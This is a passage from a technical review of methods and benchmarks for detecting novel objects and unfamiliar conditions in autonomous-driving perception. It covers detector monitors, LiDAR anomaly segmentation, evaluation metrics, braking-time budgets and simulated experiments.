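The monitor flagged sensor noise that people can barely see but that ruined PolyYolo's detections. In another trial, all 100 images from KITTI, a second dataset of German street scenes, got a p-value of 0. KITTI shows the same kinds of road users, so the monitor was most likely reacting to a different camera, but Hashemi and colleagues count the result as a success because the images come from another source. None of the experiments they describe (other datasets, random noise and deliberate attacks) isolates the effect of a novel class.

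A single deer would be a harder test because, like a pedestrian, it would affect only a small fraction of the neurons. Hashemi and colleagues drop class information from the monitor partly because pedestrians have this small effect. The score also covers the whole image, so an alarm wouldn't show where the deer is.

#### Predicting a missed person

Zimmermann and colleagues ask whether the detector has just missed a person, a more practical question than whether an object is novel. They label an image unsafe if at least one person in it has no matching box, and safe otherwise. They train their monitor on these labels, using 64,115 images of people from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs.

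The monitor compares two views of the image, one from the inner layers of the detector, YOLOv8, and one from DINO, a general-purpose network trained on unlabelled images. Two small networks turn these views into vectors of 64 numbers each. Training pushes the two vectors to point in the same direction for safe images and in different directions for unsafe ones. The safety score is the cosine of the angle between them.

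On 2,693 test images, the new monitor's score separated safe from unsafe ones with an AUROC of 92.9. The nearest-neighbour score and two other standard OOD methods reached between 52.5 and 54.3, which is close to chance. Their low results make sense because a detector mostly misses people who are small or half hidden in ordinary scenes, where nothing about the image is novel. The comparison is also uneven, since the OOD methods were trained only on safe images while the new monitor learned from examples of failure. A simpler network that used the same labels with DINO alone is a fairer comparison. With the threshold set to a false-alarm rate of 5%, 69.1% of the people in images accepted by this network had a correct box, compared with 84.5% for the new monitor and 64.3% with no monitor.

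These figures leave out the rejected images, for which a vehicle would need some fallback. The improvement is also smaller on unfamiliar styles of image. In rain, snow and fog, the share of people detected in accepted images rises from 66.1% to 71.4%. Averaged over six unfamiliar styles, including cartoons, sketches and tattoos as well as bad weather, it rises from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion claims 85% for unfamiliar styles too, but its results don't support that.

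The score doesn't require a bounding box, which removes the main obstacle for monitors of detectors. But it was trained to predict missed people, who are a known class. If the detector misses a deer on an otherwise empty road, the image counts as safe. Extending the method to novel classes would require training images with labelled novel objects, and, as with outlier exposure, it would be unclear whether the monitor works on objects unlike those examples. Zimmermann and colleagues give no latency figures, though they expect significant overhead from running two large networks.

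### Detectors that take class names as text

All the systems described so far have a class list fixed in training. An open-vocabulary detector takes its list as text when it runs. It builds on models such as CLIP, which learned from a huge number of captioned images to give a picture and a matching description similar vectors. The detector computes a vector for each region of the image and one for each class name, then labels each region with the name whose vector is closest. An operator who learns that deer are crossing the road can add "deer" to the list without retraining the detector.

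An object class can be novel in three ways. It may be missing from the labelled boxes in the training data, from the list of names the operator supplied, or from the captioned images used to pretrain the model. A mattress on the road is probably missing from the first two but not the third. It still counts as a novel class, but the model could detect it if the operator added "mattress" to the list.

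Someone has to supply the object names that a model such as CLIP matches images against. If the list contains only "car", "pedestrian" and "cyclist", a mattress can still get a wrong label or none. CLIP's usual softmax over the supplied names has no option for "none of these". A longer list covers more objects but also makes the model more likely to confuse similar ones. A catch-all name such as "obstacle" may help, but captions rarely describe things that way, and whether a mattress is an obstacle depends on where it lies.

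Listing likely hazards by name resembles the extra "unknown" class in Li and colleagues' experiment, where the examples helped with similar objects but not with others. Names take much less work to supply than example images, so the list can be far longer. It can still miss objects that nobody listed and objects that look unlike their usual pictures, such as a trailer lying on its side.

Zhang and colleagues tested CLIP as an image classifier, giving it the names of the ImageNet-1K classes as text and scoring novelty from its outputs. It was much better at detecting far unknowns than a network of the same type trained on ImageNet, including when the known classes changed in appearance. On near unknowns the comparison was inconclusive. CLIP's captioned training images very likely included many of the "unknown" classes, so the test mostly measures how well it detects that an object fits none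 of the names on the list. Zhang and colleagues add that most existing novelty scores don't work with CLIP used this way, and that better ones might change the result. Their test used whole images, so it doesn't show how often an open-vocabulary detector would draw a box around an object that nobody had named.

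## Labelled road-scene benchmarks

Road-scene benchmarks test how well a monitor can locate unknown objects in street images or laser scans that also contain known ones. The unknown objects are often tiny. In LostAndFound, an early dataset of hazards on German streets, the average hazard covers 0.08% of the image.

### Staged, pasted in or met by chance

Unknown objects are rare on real roads, so researchers usually place them there or paste them into images. Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021), in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, and Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, describe the main datasets:

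| Dataset | Sensor | Test size | Source of unknown objects | Labels | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LostAndFound | Stereo camera | 1,203 images | Staged | Pixels | Yes |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | One camera | 275 images | Staged | Pixels | No |
| Fishyscapes Static | One camera | 1,000 images | Pasted in | Pixels | No |
| RoadAnomaly21 | Web photographs | 100 images | Met by chance | Pixels | No |
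| RoadObstacle21 | One camera | 327 images | Staged | Pixels | Short sequences |
| CODA | Camera and LiDAR | 1,500 scenes | Met by chance | Boxes | No |
| STU | Eight cameras and LiDAR | 8,022 scans | 68 sequences staged, 2 met by chance | LiDAR points and objects | Yes |

LostAndFound has the same camera set-up as Cityscapes, a collection of German street scenes whose 19 classes serve as the known classes in most of these benchmarks. Chan and colleagues found labelling mistakes in LostAndFound. The dataset also includes children and bicycles among its unknown objects, although Cityscapes contains both. Fishyscapes reuses some LostAndFound images and adds a set of Cityscapes images with unknown objects pasted in.

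SegmentMeIfYouCan consists of two datasets with different tasks. RoadAnomaly21 contains web photographs of 26 kinds of unknown object, such as animals and unusual vehicles, and the average object covers 4% of the image. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023), a survey, notes that the objects are on or near the road. For RoadObstacle21, the researchers put 31 kinds of object, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, on roads in Germany and Switzerland. These objects cover 0.1% of the image on average. The test labels of both datasets are private, which makes it harder to tune a method to them.

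CODA collects unusual objects from the validation sets of existing driving datasets and labels them with bounding boxes. A 2022 extension adds nearly 4,900 images. The objects are real and unstaged, but Nekrasov and colleagues argue that some, such as traffic cones and barriers, may also appear in the training data.

STU is a dataset for LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. To stage a scene, two spotters watched for traffic at either end of a quiet road while a third person put down an object and a fourth drove past at up to 50 km/h. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), another survey, praises its mix of staged and natural objects, but only two of the 70 sequences contain natural ones. Staging also favours objects one person can carry. Most STU objects are less than a metre high, and an overturned trailer would be hard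 to stage.

Nekrasov and colleagues labelled unknown objects up to 150 metres away, but their benchmark scores only those within 50 metres, because the labels in its main training set, SemanticKITTI, stop there. A vehicle at 72 km/h covers 50 metres in 2.5 seconds. The benchmark also leaves out objects with fewer than five LiDAR points, which are the hardest to detect.

### How a good pixel score can hide a missed object

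Pixel benchmarks mostly report average precision (AP). To compute it, rank all pixels by novelty score and go down the list. At each point, precision P is the share of pixels so far that are unknown, and recall R is the share of all unknown pixels found so far. AP averages the precision over the recall:

AP = Σ_n (R_n − R_{n−1}) · P_n

A random ranking gets an AP about equal to the share of unknown pixels, so AP depends on prevalence, unlike AUROC.

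Object-level measures first group the flagged pixels or points into objects. A predicted object usually counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with a real one exceeds 50%. IoU is the area the two share divided by the area they cover together. With TP correct objects, FP false ones and FN missed ones, STU uses

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

recognition quality = TP / (TP + FP/2 + FN/2)

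Panoptic quality multiplies recognition quality by the average IoU of the correct objects.

Suppose an image of two million pixels shows an overturned trailer of 9,900 pixels and a brick of 100. The monitor outlines the trailer with an IoU of 0.9 and scores every trailer pixel above every normal pixel, but it scores the brick like ordinary asphalt.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| AP | 99% |
| Normal pixels flagged when catching 95% of unknown pixels (FPR95) | 0% |
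| Object recall | 50% |
| Recognition quality | 67% |
| Panoptic quality | 60% |

If a trailer accounts for 99% of the unknown pixels in a scene and a brick for the rest, an otherwise perfect detector that misses the brick loses one percentage point of AP and still has an FPR95 of 0%. The brick could still damage a tyre or make a motorcyclist fall.

Object-level measures also have faults. An object that the monitor covers with an IoU of 0.45 counts as missed, although that detection could be enough for a vehicle to brake. Ordinary IoU also penalises a monitor that marks two neighbouring objects as one. Chan and colleagues use an adjusted version, sIoU, that removes most of this penalty. In their illustration, where one prediction covers two adjacent objects, IoU is 0.50 and sIoU is 0.99.

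### Pixel flags beyond the edge of the road

The standard LostAndFound score covers only the road and pavement. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (De Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026) compares results under this protocol with results on the full image. PixOOD compares small patches of an image with stored examples of each known class and flags patches that fit none. With a model trained on Cityscapes, its average precision (AP) was 87.46% under the standard protocol and 0.20% on the full image.

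The full-image result is close to chance, because about 0.12% of LostAndFound's pixels belong to unknown objects. FPR95, here the share of normal pixels flagged, rose from 1.81% to 70.49%. Chan and colleagues write that LostAndFound labels only the road and the unknown objects on it, so a strange object elsewhere would count as normal. Some of the extra flags may therefore have been reasonable, but such objects can't fill 70% of a street scene.

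A vehicle could also ignore flags outside the road, but it would have to find the road's edge itself, whereas the benchmark takes the edge from the labels. If the vehicle misplaced the edge, it could ignore an object that was on the road. Even with the edge in the right place, it would ignore a deer on the verge until the deer stepped onto the road.

De Martino and colleagues also raised PixOOD's speed from about 4 to 75 images per second on an embedded computer suitable for vehicles, mainly by moving a slow scoring step to the graphics processor and compiling the network for the hardware. They reached this speed with images reduced to 640 pixels across, but measured the LostAndFound accuracy at 2,048 pixels. At the smaller size, an object of average size in that dataset would shrink from about 41 × 41 pixels to 13 × 13, slightly smaller than one of the patches that PixOOD scores. The accuracy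 measured at full size may therefore not hold at 640 pixels.

### Boxes from a detector trained on painted-in objects

Ilyas and colleagues' ordinary detector missed most unknown objects on two of three test sets, so they tried training it to draw boxes around such objects.

SynOE-OD trains a detector on the seven known classes plus one class for everything unusual, using synthetic examples of unusual objects. ChatGPT was used to list 90 objects that would be unusual in a street, from alligators to vacuum cleaners. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, then painted these into real street scenes. Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, checked whether each object had actually appeared and drew a tight box around it.

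| | RoadObstacle | LostAndFound | RoadAnomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown objects found, known classes only | 25.5% | 28.7% | 60.9% |
| Unknown objects found, SynOE-OD | 85.2% | 64.6% | 57.3% |
| Boxes matching no unknown object, known classes only | 144 | 3,932 | 6,772 |
| Boxes matching no unknown object, SynOE-OD | 471 | 2,565 | 1,222 |

On RoadObstacle, half of the new detector's boxes for the unknown class were correct. The comparison of false boxes slightly favours SynOE-OD because every box from the ordinary detector counted as a detection of an unknown object, even if it was around a car. VOS, which generates artificial outliers in feature space and trains the detector to label boxes but not where to draw them, found only 2.9% of the unknown objects on RoadObstacle.

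The OoDIS benchmark scores individual objects on three of the road datasets. For boxes, it uses average precision (AP), averaged over IoU thresholds from 50% to 95%. Grounding DINO, with a set of text prompts and no special training, achieved the strongest earlier result.

| Box AP on OoDIS | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | Fishyscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UGainS, which builds objects from pixel scores | 8.1 | 11.7 | 15.6 |
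| Grounding DINO with prompts | 48.5 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| Grounding DINO trained with SynOE-OD | 55.6 | 29.4 | 39.2 |

The variety of the training examples apparently matters more than whether they match the test objects. Of the 90 listed objects, 20 also occur in the test sets. When Ilyas and colleagues removed those 20 and retrained the detector, the Grounding DINO version's AP on LostAndFound fell from 29.2 to 25.6. Removing 20 other objects that appear in none of the tests lowered it to 25.1.

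The boxes matter even more, since AP on RoadObstacle was 1.3 without the step that tightened them and 46.9 with it. When the researchers left some of the painted-in objects unlabelled, AP on RoadAnomaly fell from 26.0 to 20.0 for one detector and from 29.3 to 20.1 for another. This supports the explanation that detectors learn to treat unlabelled objects as background.

Longer training also made the detector better at known classes and worse at unknown ones. Between the first and fourth pass through the training data, AP for known classes rose from about 34 to 41, while AP on LostAndFound fell from 36.1 to 27.5. Stopping training when known-class accuracy peaks may therefore leave a detector much less able to detect unknown objects. Ilyas and colleagues compared training settings by their results on the test datasets, so the reported scores may be somewhat too high.

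### Flagging objects in LiDAR scans

#### Class names as a reference

*ALOOD* (Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues, 2026) uses language to score the boxes of a LiDAR detector. During training, the method writes a sentence about each known object, giving details such as its class, position and size, and converts the sentence into a vector with CLIP's text encoder. A small network learns to turn the detector's features for that object into a similar vector. In operation, ALOOD compares each box only with the names of the known classes, so it doesn't need names for unknown objects. It multiplies the highest similarity by the length of the object's vector and flags the object if the result is low.

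Kösel and colleagues tested on nuScenes, a set of 1,000 driving scenes, and treated nine of its leftover classes as unknown. They left every scene containing an object from these classes out of training so that the detector could not learn to treat those objects as background. They tried two versions of the CenterPoint detector, one that divides the point cloud into small cubes (voxels) and one that divides it into vertical columns (pillars). FPR95 is the share of unknown objects accepted as known when the threshold is set to accept 95% of known objects.

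| Method | FPR95, voxels | AUROC, voxels | FPR95, pillars | AUROC, pillars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 44.6 | 88.9 | 46.0 | 90.4 |
| Energy | 73.8 | 82.2 | 89.2 | 78.8 |
| Training on rescaled known objects | 37.0 | 89.0 | 66.7 | 84.2 |
| ALOOD | 37.3 | 90.2 | 38.8 | 91.2 |

The rescaling method, from an earlier paper by the same group, trains a classifier on known objects rescaled to unnatural sizes. Its FPR95 is marginally better than ALOOD's with a voxel-based detector but far worse with a pillar-based one. Changing the detector can therefore severely degrade a monitor's performance even when the roads and objects stay the same. ALOOD is more stable, but it still accepts more than a third of the unknown objects as known. The figures exclude objects for which the detector drew no box.

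#### Single points

On STU, methods score every LiDAR point, so objects don't need bounding boxes. An average validation scan has about 99,000 normal points within scoring range but only 45 unknown ones.

The first methods adapted to STU from camera images did badly. The best, an ensemble of three networks, had an AP of 6.9% on the validation set. Nekrasov and colleagues show a typical failure, in which the model confidently labelled a chair on the road as "other vehicle". Several methods have since improved on these results. REL, from *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), trains on artificial outliers. NDP, from *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), also trains on them and learns how to weight an energy-like score. LIDO, from *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026),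 models the features of the known classes. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) adds information from the eight cameras to LIDO.

| Method | AP | FPR95 | Normal points flagged per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 6.9 | 37.3 | about 36,900 |
| REL | 10.7 | 11.6 | about 11,500 |
| LIDO | 27.5 | 34.9 | about 34,500 |
| ReinSeg | 35.7 | 10.6 | about 10,500 |
| NDP | 74.2 | 1.4 | about 1,400 |

The last column applies each FPR95 to an average scan, with the threshold set to catch 95% of unknown points. Even NDP would then flag roughly 33 normal points for each unknown one. The methods also rank differently by AP than by FPR95. LIDO has a far higher AP than REL but flags three times as many normal points. This is because AP is higher when few normal points rank near the top, while FPR95 depends on the unknown points that are hardest to detect.

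ReinSeg's published comparison omits NDP, which has twice ReinSeg's AP on the same validation set. ReinSeg improves on LIDO's AP, from 27.5 to 35.7, but real camera images account for only 2.7 points of that gain. The other 5.5 points came from retraining LIDO on STU's own streets and adding a small network that doesn't use images.

NDP's advantage comes largely from its artificial outliers. The method picks a patch of road in a training scan, raises some of its points into a smooth bump and labels the bump as unknown. Training only on leftover objects such as bins and parking meters gave an AP of 2.1%, while training only on the bumps gave 67.1%. Most of STU's unknown objects stand on the road, so training on unexpected bumps suits them well. The network might be worse at detecting unknown objects that hang over the road.

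On STU's hidden test set, NDP has an AUROC of 99.3% and an AP of 61.3%, but its object recall is only 25.6%. MaxLogit, a simple baseline that uses the highest logit, has an AP of only 0.95% but a slightly higher object recall of 26.1%. MaxLogit produces about 23 false objects for each real one and NDP about 0.4, as calculated from their recall and recognition quality. NDP therefore greatly reduces false alarms but finds no more objects than the baseline by this measure. It may have partly flagged some of the objects it missed, since an object counted as found only if the IoU exceeded 50%.

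### The same method on a different dataset

In these benchmarks, the most direct evidence of how well a method transfers is its results on several datasets. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) compares its method, VL-Anomaly, with the earlier Mask2Anomaly on both parts of Fishyscapes. The table adds results from the other papers.

| Method | Measure | Easier test | Harder test |
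|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Anomaly | Pixel AP | 90.4, Fishyscapes Static | 46.0, Fishyscapes Lost and Found |
| VL-Anomaly | Pixel AP | 90.7, Fishyscapes Static | 69.5, Fishyscapes Lost and Found |
| SynOE-OD (Grounding DINO) | Box AP | 55.6, RoadObstacle | 29.4, RoadAnomaly |
| MaxLogit | Point AP | 53.9, SemanticKITTI | 2.0, STU validation |
| NDP | Point AP | 74.2, STU validation | 61.3, STU test |

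On Fishyscapes, Mask2Anomaly and VL-Anomaly have nearly equal AP on pasted objects, but VL-Anomaly scores 23 points higher on real ones. A developer who tested only on pasted objects, which may have edges or lighting that make them easier to detect, would have seen no reason to prefer VL-Anomaly. Rarer unknown pixels could explain part of the fall in AP from pasted to real objects, but AUROC also fell, from 98.3 to 93.6 for Mask2Anomaly and from 98.7 to 96.0 for VL-Anomaly.

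MaxLogit's AUROC, by contrast, dropped only from 90.7 on SemanticKITTI to 87.3 on STU, so much of its steep fall in AP probably reflects how few unknown points STU contains. Comparing AP between datasets without checking the prevalence of unknown points can make a method seem to have stopped working.

SynOE-OD does worse on RoadAnomaly even though that dataset has larger objects on average, which should make it easier. The gap remains for small objects alone, where AP is 46.1 on RoadObstacle, 19.7 on Fishyscapes and 7.4 on RoadAnomaly. Ilyas and colleagues point to the unfamiliar viewpoints of RoadAnomaly's web photographs and to groups such as flocks of sheep, since their training images had at most three unusual objects each. A larger network gave the best result on RoadObstacle, which resembles the training images, but the worst on RoadAnomaly.

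Training data from similar roads also helped. Adding Cityscapes, which was recorded in the same country and with the same camera set-up as LostAndFound, raised AP on LostAndFound by 3.3 points for one detector and 4.3 for another, though a third did not benefit. It made almost no difference on the other two datasets. A developer may therefore gain more from recording ordinary traffic with the vehicle's own camera than from adding miscellaneous street scenes.

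The test set may be harder than the validation set, since AP fell for four of the five baselines as well as for NDP. But NDP's object recall roughly halved, from 50.5% to 25.6%, while the baselines' barely changed, so some of NDP's settings may have suited the validation sequences in particular.

### Video, but no detection delay

LostAndFound, RoadObstacle21, STU and Street Obstacle Sequences all contain sequences. The last is a set of 20 staged videos with distance information. The results above don't include the detection delay or the distance at which a method first detected an object. Nekrasov and colleagues ran their baselines on single scans. Pixel AP pools all frames, so an object that the monitor flags only when it is ten metres away can still contribute many correct pixels.

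The papers do report computing latency. Zhang and colleagues measured 45.9 milliseconds per scan for ReinSeg on a desktop graphics card. A vehicle at 72 km/h travels less than a metre in that time. They also split AP by distance and found that the cameras raised it in every range, by about six points up to 20 metres. These figures are still averages over scan points, and they don't show when the monitor first detected each object.

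STU would allow a better test because each unknown object has its own label throughout a sequence and scans arrive about ten times a second. A researcher could choose a detection threshold that gives a set number of false alarms per hour on roads without unknown objects, then record the distance at which each unknown object's score first passes that threshold. The 50-metre limit would have to be removed, since it would give the same result to a method that first detects a chair at 100 metres and one that first detects it at 50. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a 2024 preprint that proposes latency-aware metrics for road-anomaly video, together with a photorealistic dataset.

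### Detecting an obstacle without naming it

A vehicle can often avoid an unknown object without recognising that it is unknown. RoadObstacle21's labels therefore separate drivable road from any object on it, whether a pedestrian or a sleigh. This also avoids disputes over class boundaries, such as whether a rickshaw counts as a car. Chan and colleagues consider this task the more practical one for automated driving.

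With LiDAR, the traditional method removes the points that belong to the ground and groups the rest into obstacles. It can detect a mattress without a label for one, because a mattress reflects laser pulses like any other object. Deciding where the ground ends is difficult, however. Nekrasov and colleagues note that ground removal is sensitive to its settings and misses many small objects. For example, laser beams that are 0.2 degrees apart vertically are 17 centimetres apart at 50 metres, so a brick may fall between two of them. A more sensitive setting would also pick up bumps and kerbs. On STU, when LIDO caught 95% of unknown points, 97% of the normal points it wrongly flagged lay on the road surface, where false alarms are most likely to cause braking.

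An occupancy network divides the space around the vehicle into voxels and predicts which are occupied. Many versions also predict a class for each voxel, but the planner can avoid an occupied voxel even if the class is wrong. The planner can therefore avoid an object even when a detector would have drawn no box around it. The network still depends on its training data, though. If it infers occupancy from camera images, it has learned what solid things usually look like and may miss an unusual one. Researchers have therefore begun to add novelty scores to voxels too.

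Some occupied space is harmless. A plastic bag drifting across the lane, steam from a drain and dense exhaust can reflect laser pulses, and a vehicle that brakes hard for them may cause a rear-end collision. If engineers filter out thin or short-lived returns, they may also remove the first few points from a real object. Smoke is harder still to handle because it may be harmless itself but hide a stopped car.

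Standing water causes the opposite error. An obstacle detector may treat it as drivable road because its surface is flat, and neither cameras nor ordinary LiDAR can measure its depth. A missing manhole cover is similar, because the hazard is a hole rather than an object. The vehicle also sometimes needs to identify a solid obstacle. A deer and a cardboard box at the roadside may fill the same number of voxels, but only the deer is likely to run into the road.

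## Simulated driving and the time left to brake

Driving simulators can measure the time between the appearance of something new and the alarm, which the road benchmarks leave out. The researcher chooses the frame in which the change begins, the virtual camera delivers consecutive frames, and the vehicle either stops in time or hits something. The researcher can also repeat a run with and without the monitor and count the collisions it prevents. Few experiments do this, and most of those that do change the weather or the sensor instead of adding a novel object.

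### One second at 50 km/h

A vehicle with speed v and deceleration a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. If an object comes into view at distance d, the time left for everything before the brakes act is

t = d/v − v/(2a)

At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and a deceleration of 6 m/s², stopping takes about 16 m. An object first visible at 30 m therefore leaves 14 m, which the vehicle covers in one second, or ten frames at 10 Hz. The time depends heavily on speed and on how far the camera can see:

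| Speed | Visible at 30 m | Visible at 50 m | Visible at 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 2.9 s | 5.3 s | 11.3 s |
| 50 km/h | 1.0 s | 2.4 s | 6.0 s |
| 72 km/h | too late | 0.8 s | 3.3 s |
| 100 km/h | too late | too late | 1.3 s |

On a wet road with a deceleration of 4 m/s², the one second shrinks to 0.4.

The monitor can't use the whole second. In the earlier deer example, confirming the flag and processing the last frame took 0.25 seconds. If the vehicle also waits up to 0.1 seconds for the next frame, plans in 0.02 and takes 0.2 to build up brake pressure, the total can reach almost 0.6 seconds. That leaves about four frames in which the object can still be too small to get a high score.

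Braking slightly too late has a large effect on impact speed because the vehicle loses most of its speed in the last few metres. The vehicle hits the object at 21 km/h if the brakes act 0.2 seconds too late, and at 33 km/h if they act 0.5 seconds too late.

### From a strange image to an alarm

In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) built a monitor that turns each image into a nonconformity score, each score into a p-value, and a series of p-values into an alarm. They tested two ways of computing the score.

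One version uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses an image into a range of possible codes instead of a single one. The monitor draws N codes from this range, rebuilds an image from each and measures the squared difference from the original. The other version uses a one-class network, which is trained to map every training image close to a single point and scores an image by the squared distance between its output and that point.

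Conformal prediction then converts the score into the same kind of p-value that Hashemi and colleagues use, which is the share of calibration images that score at least as high. For independent, ordinary images, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whichever score is used. At 20 frames per second, even a threshold of 0.01 would therefore cause a false alarm every five seconds on average.

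To avoid this, the monitor combines N p-values in a martingale, which behaves like a gambler's capital in a fair game:

M = ∫₀¹ Π_k ε · p_k^(ε−1) dε

For a fixed ε, each p-value multiplies the capital by ε · p^(ε−1), a factor that averages 1 over ordinary images. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.5 multiplies the capital by 0.71 and a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5. Ten p-values of 0.01 in a row multiply it by almost ten million. The integral averages over all values of ε, so the developer doesn't have to choose one.

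The one-class version applies this formula to the last N frames and raises an alarm when ln M passes a threshold. The VAE version applies it to the N rebuilt copies of a single frame, then adds up the results over time with CUSUM:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + ln M_{t−1} − δ)

The allowance δ keeps S near zero in ordinary driving.

Neither version is quite a fair game, because rebuilt copies of one image share its oddities and neighbouring frames share each other's. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge the problem for neighbouring frames and use a short window to limit it. Even so, calibrated p-values no longer guarantee a particular false alarm rate, so Cai and Koutsoukos chose the alarm thresholds by a search.

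### Rain in the braking test, lines on the road in the steering test

The braking experiment took place in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A car approached a stopped vehicle from about 100 m away at 90 to 100 km/h. One network estimated the distance from camera images, and a second used that estimate to control the brakes. The distance network was trained on images with a rain setting between 0 and 20 on a scale of 0 to 100.

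Cai and Koutsoukos ran 200 simulations. The rain stayed within the training range in 108 of them and gradually rose past 20 in the other 92. They measured the detection delay from the frame in which the rain passed 20. Both monitors detected the change in all 92 runs. The table gives the fastest settings that produced no false alarms in the 108 runs where the rain stayed within the training range.

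| Monitor | Average delay | Processing time per frame |
|---|---|---|
| VAE, N = 5 | 19.8 frames (0.99 s) | 19 ms |
| VAE, N = 10 | 18.7 frames (0.93 s) | 37 ms |
| VAE, N = 20 | 18.5 frames (0.92 s) | 75 ms |
| One-class network, N = 10 | 17.8 frames (0.89 s) | 2 ms |
| One-class network, N = 20 | 13.3 frames (0.66 s) | 2 ms |

The VAE with N = 20 is too slow for this camera, which delivers a frame every 50 milliseconds. The one-class network computes only one score per frame, so a longer window adds almost no processing time.

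The absence of false alarms is weak evidence that they are rare. If each of the 108 runs lasted about seven seconds, as one illustrated run did, they total less than 13 minutes of driving. Seeing no false alarms in that time would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of 14 an hour.

The delay also depends on how the rain began. The rain setting rose by 0.1 to 0.5 points per frame, so an image just above 20 looked almost the same as one just below it. Over 18.7 frames, the setting rose by another 2 to 9 points. An abrupt change could trigger the alarm sooner. With N = 10, images whose ten copies all scored higher than all but one of the 2,040 calibration images would each add about 38 to S and pass the threshold of 156 in five frames. But each image would have to be strange as a whole, and a deer at 30 m covers only a small part of the image.

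An ordinary speed-limit sign resembled a novel object more than the rain did. In one run that counted as normal, the VAE reconstructed the sign poorly, and its score rose until the car had passed. The one-class version reacted less because it averaged over a window, which Cai and Koutsoukos treat as an advantage. Averaging helps with an ordinary sign, but it would also weaken the response to a novel object in view for only a few frames.

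The simulated rain changed only the images and did not make the road slippery. In one illustrated run, it made the distance estimate wrong by almost 11 m and the car crashed. The crash shows that the change was dangerous, but not that the monitor would have helped, because each test run ended as soon as the monitor raised an alarm.

The steering experiment tested a local change, black lines painted on the road to mislead a network steering a car around a right-hand corner. The monitors detected the lines in all 105 runs, and the car crashed in 69 of them. The lines were new to the monitors but were not a physical obstacle. Cai and Koutsoukos do not report a detection delay for this test. They had trained and calibrated the monitors on only 633 images with two kinds of weather, so other unfamiliar conditions might have triggered the alarm too.

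### Checking the order of frames

In *CODiT*, Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) score short video clips instead of single images. They take 16-frame windows of ordinary video and leave each one unchanged, speed it up, shuffle its frames, reverse it or reverse its second half. They then train a network to identify which of these they did. The network should make more mistakes on unfamiliar video, so its error serves as the nonconformity score.

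The method repeats this 20 times with randomly chosen changes and combines the p-values with Fisher's method. For n p-values with product q, the combined value is

q · Σ_{i=0}^{n−1} (−ln q)^i / i!

Two p-values of 0.1, for example, combine to 0.056. The chance of wrongly flagging an ordinary window stays below the chosen limit if the calibration windows are independent of one another and of the new window. For this to hold across a stream of windows, each window would need a new calibration set. That is impractical, so Kaur and colleagues reuse a fixed set. In their tests, the false alarm rate matched the limit on average.

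They edited recordings from CARLA to add weather or darkness gradually, and compared their method with three others, including the VAE monitor of Cai and Koutsoukos. In the table, the first number is the average delay, measured in windows, at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of normal windows, and the second is the AUROC in percent.

| Change | VAE | β-VAE, a variant | Movement between frames | CODiT |
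|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 33.1 / 52 | 19.7 / 41 | 5.4 / 86 | 0 / 99.7 |
| Snow | none given / 53 | 0.3 / 98 | 0 / 96 | 0 / 97 |
| Night | 72.8 / 51 | 4.1 / 96 | 85.4 / 75 | 1.4 / 99 |

A monitor that flagged 5% of windows at random would let 19 pass on average before flagging one. The VAE monitor, which had detected rain in every run of its own experiment, did worse than this random monitor in fog and darkness, possibly because they remove detail and so make an image easier to reconstruct. In fog, the β-VAE's AUROC was below chance.

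CODiT's delay of 0 means that it flagged the first window that counted as changed. It still needs 16 frames to fill a window, which takes 1.6 seconds at 10 Hz. A window with only a few changed frames might trigger an earlier alarm, but a system that had to wait for a full window of new frames would exceed the one-second budget before computing anything.

Kaur and colleagues also tested a frozen camera and recordings of skidding cars. Individual frames look normal in both cases, so a method that examines the order of frames has a clear advantage. They did not test novel objects. A deer leaping across the road might disturb the expected order of frames, but a mattress lying in the road probably wouldn't, because it moves through the image like any other stationary object.

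### Unfamiliar inputs that do no harm

In the steering experiment, 36 of the 105 alarms occurred in runs where the car did not crash. Lin, Dutta and colleagues argue in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) that a monitor should predict danger instead of unfamiliarity. They trained a controller to balance a pole on a cart, then changed gravity and the pole's length and mass. Many of the resulting movements were very improbable under the training conditions, but the controller often kept the pole upright.

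Their monitor predicts the vehicle's path over the next five steps and calculates how much farther than a required minimum the vehicle will stay from every obstacle. It then subtracts a margin based on its recent prediction errors and raises an alarm if nothing is left. The margin grows when the predictions have been too optimistic. The monitor also collects cases it predicted badly, which developers can use to train additional prediction models.

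They tested this on a simulated miniature racing car with faulty LiDAR, and on a simulated race car with five other cars around it instead of the one it had trained with. "Warning" is the average number of steps between the alarm and the safety violation, with a maximum of five.

| | Recall | Warning | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five LiDAR beams missing, prediction only | 48% | 2.9 steps | 100% |
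| Five LiDAR beams missing, full method | 94% | 4.8 steps | 76% |
| Five other cars, prediction only | 82% | 4.2 steps | 71% |
| Five other cars, full method | 98% | 4.9 steps | 59% |

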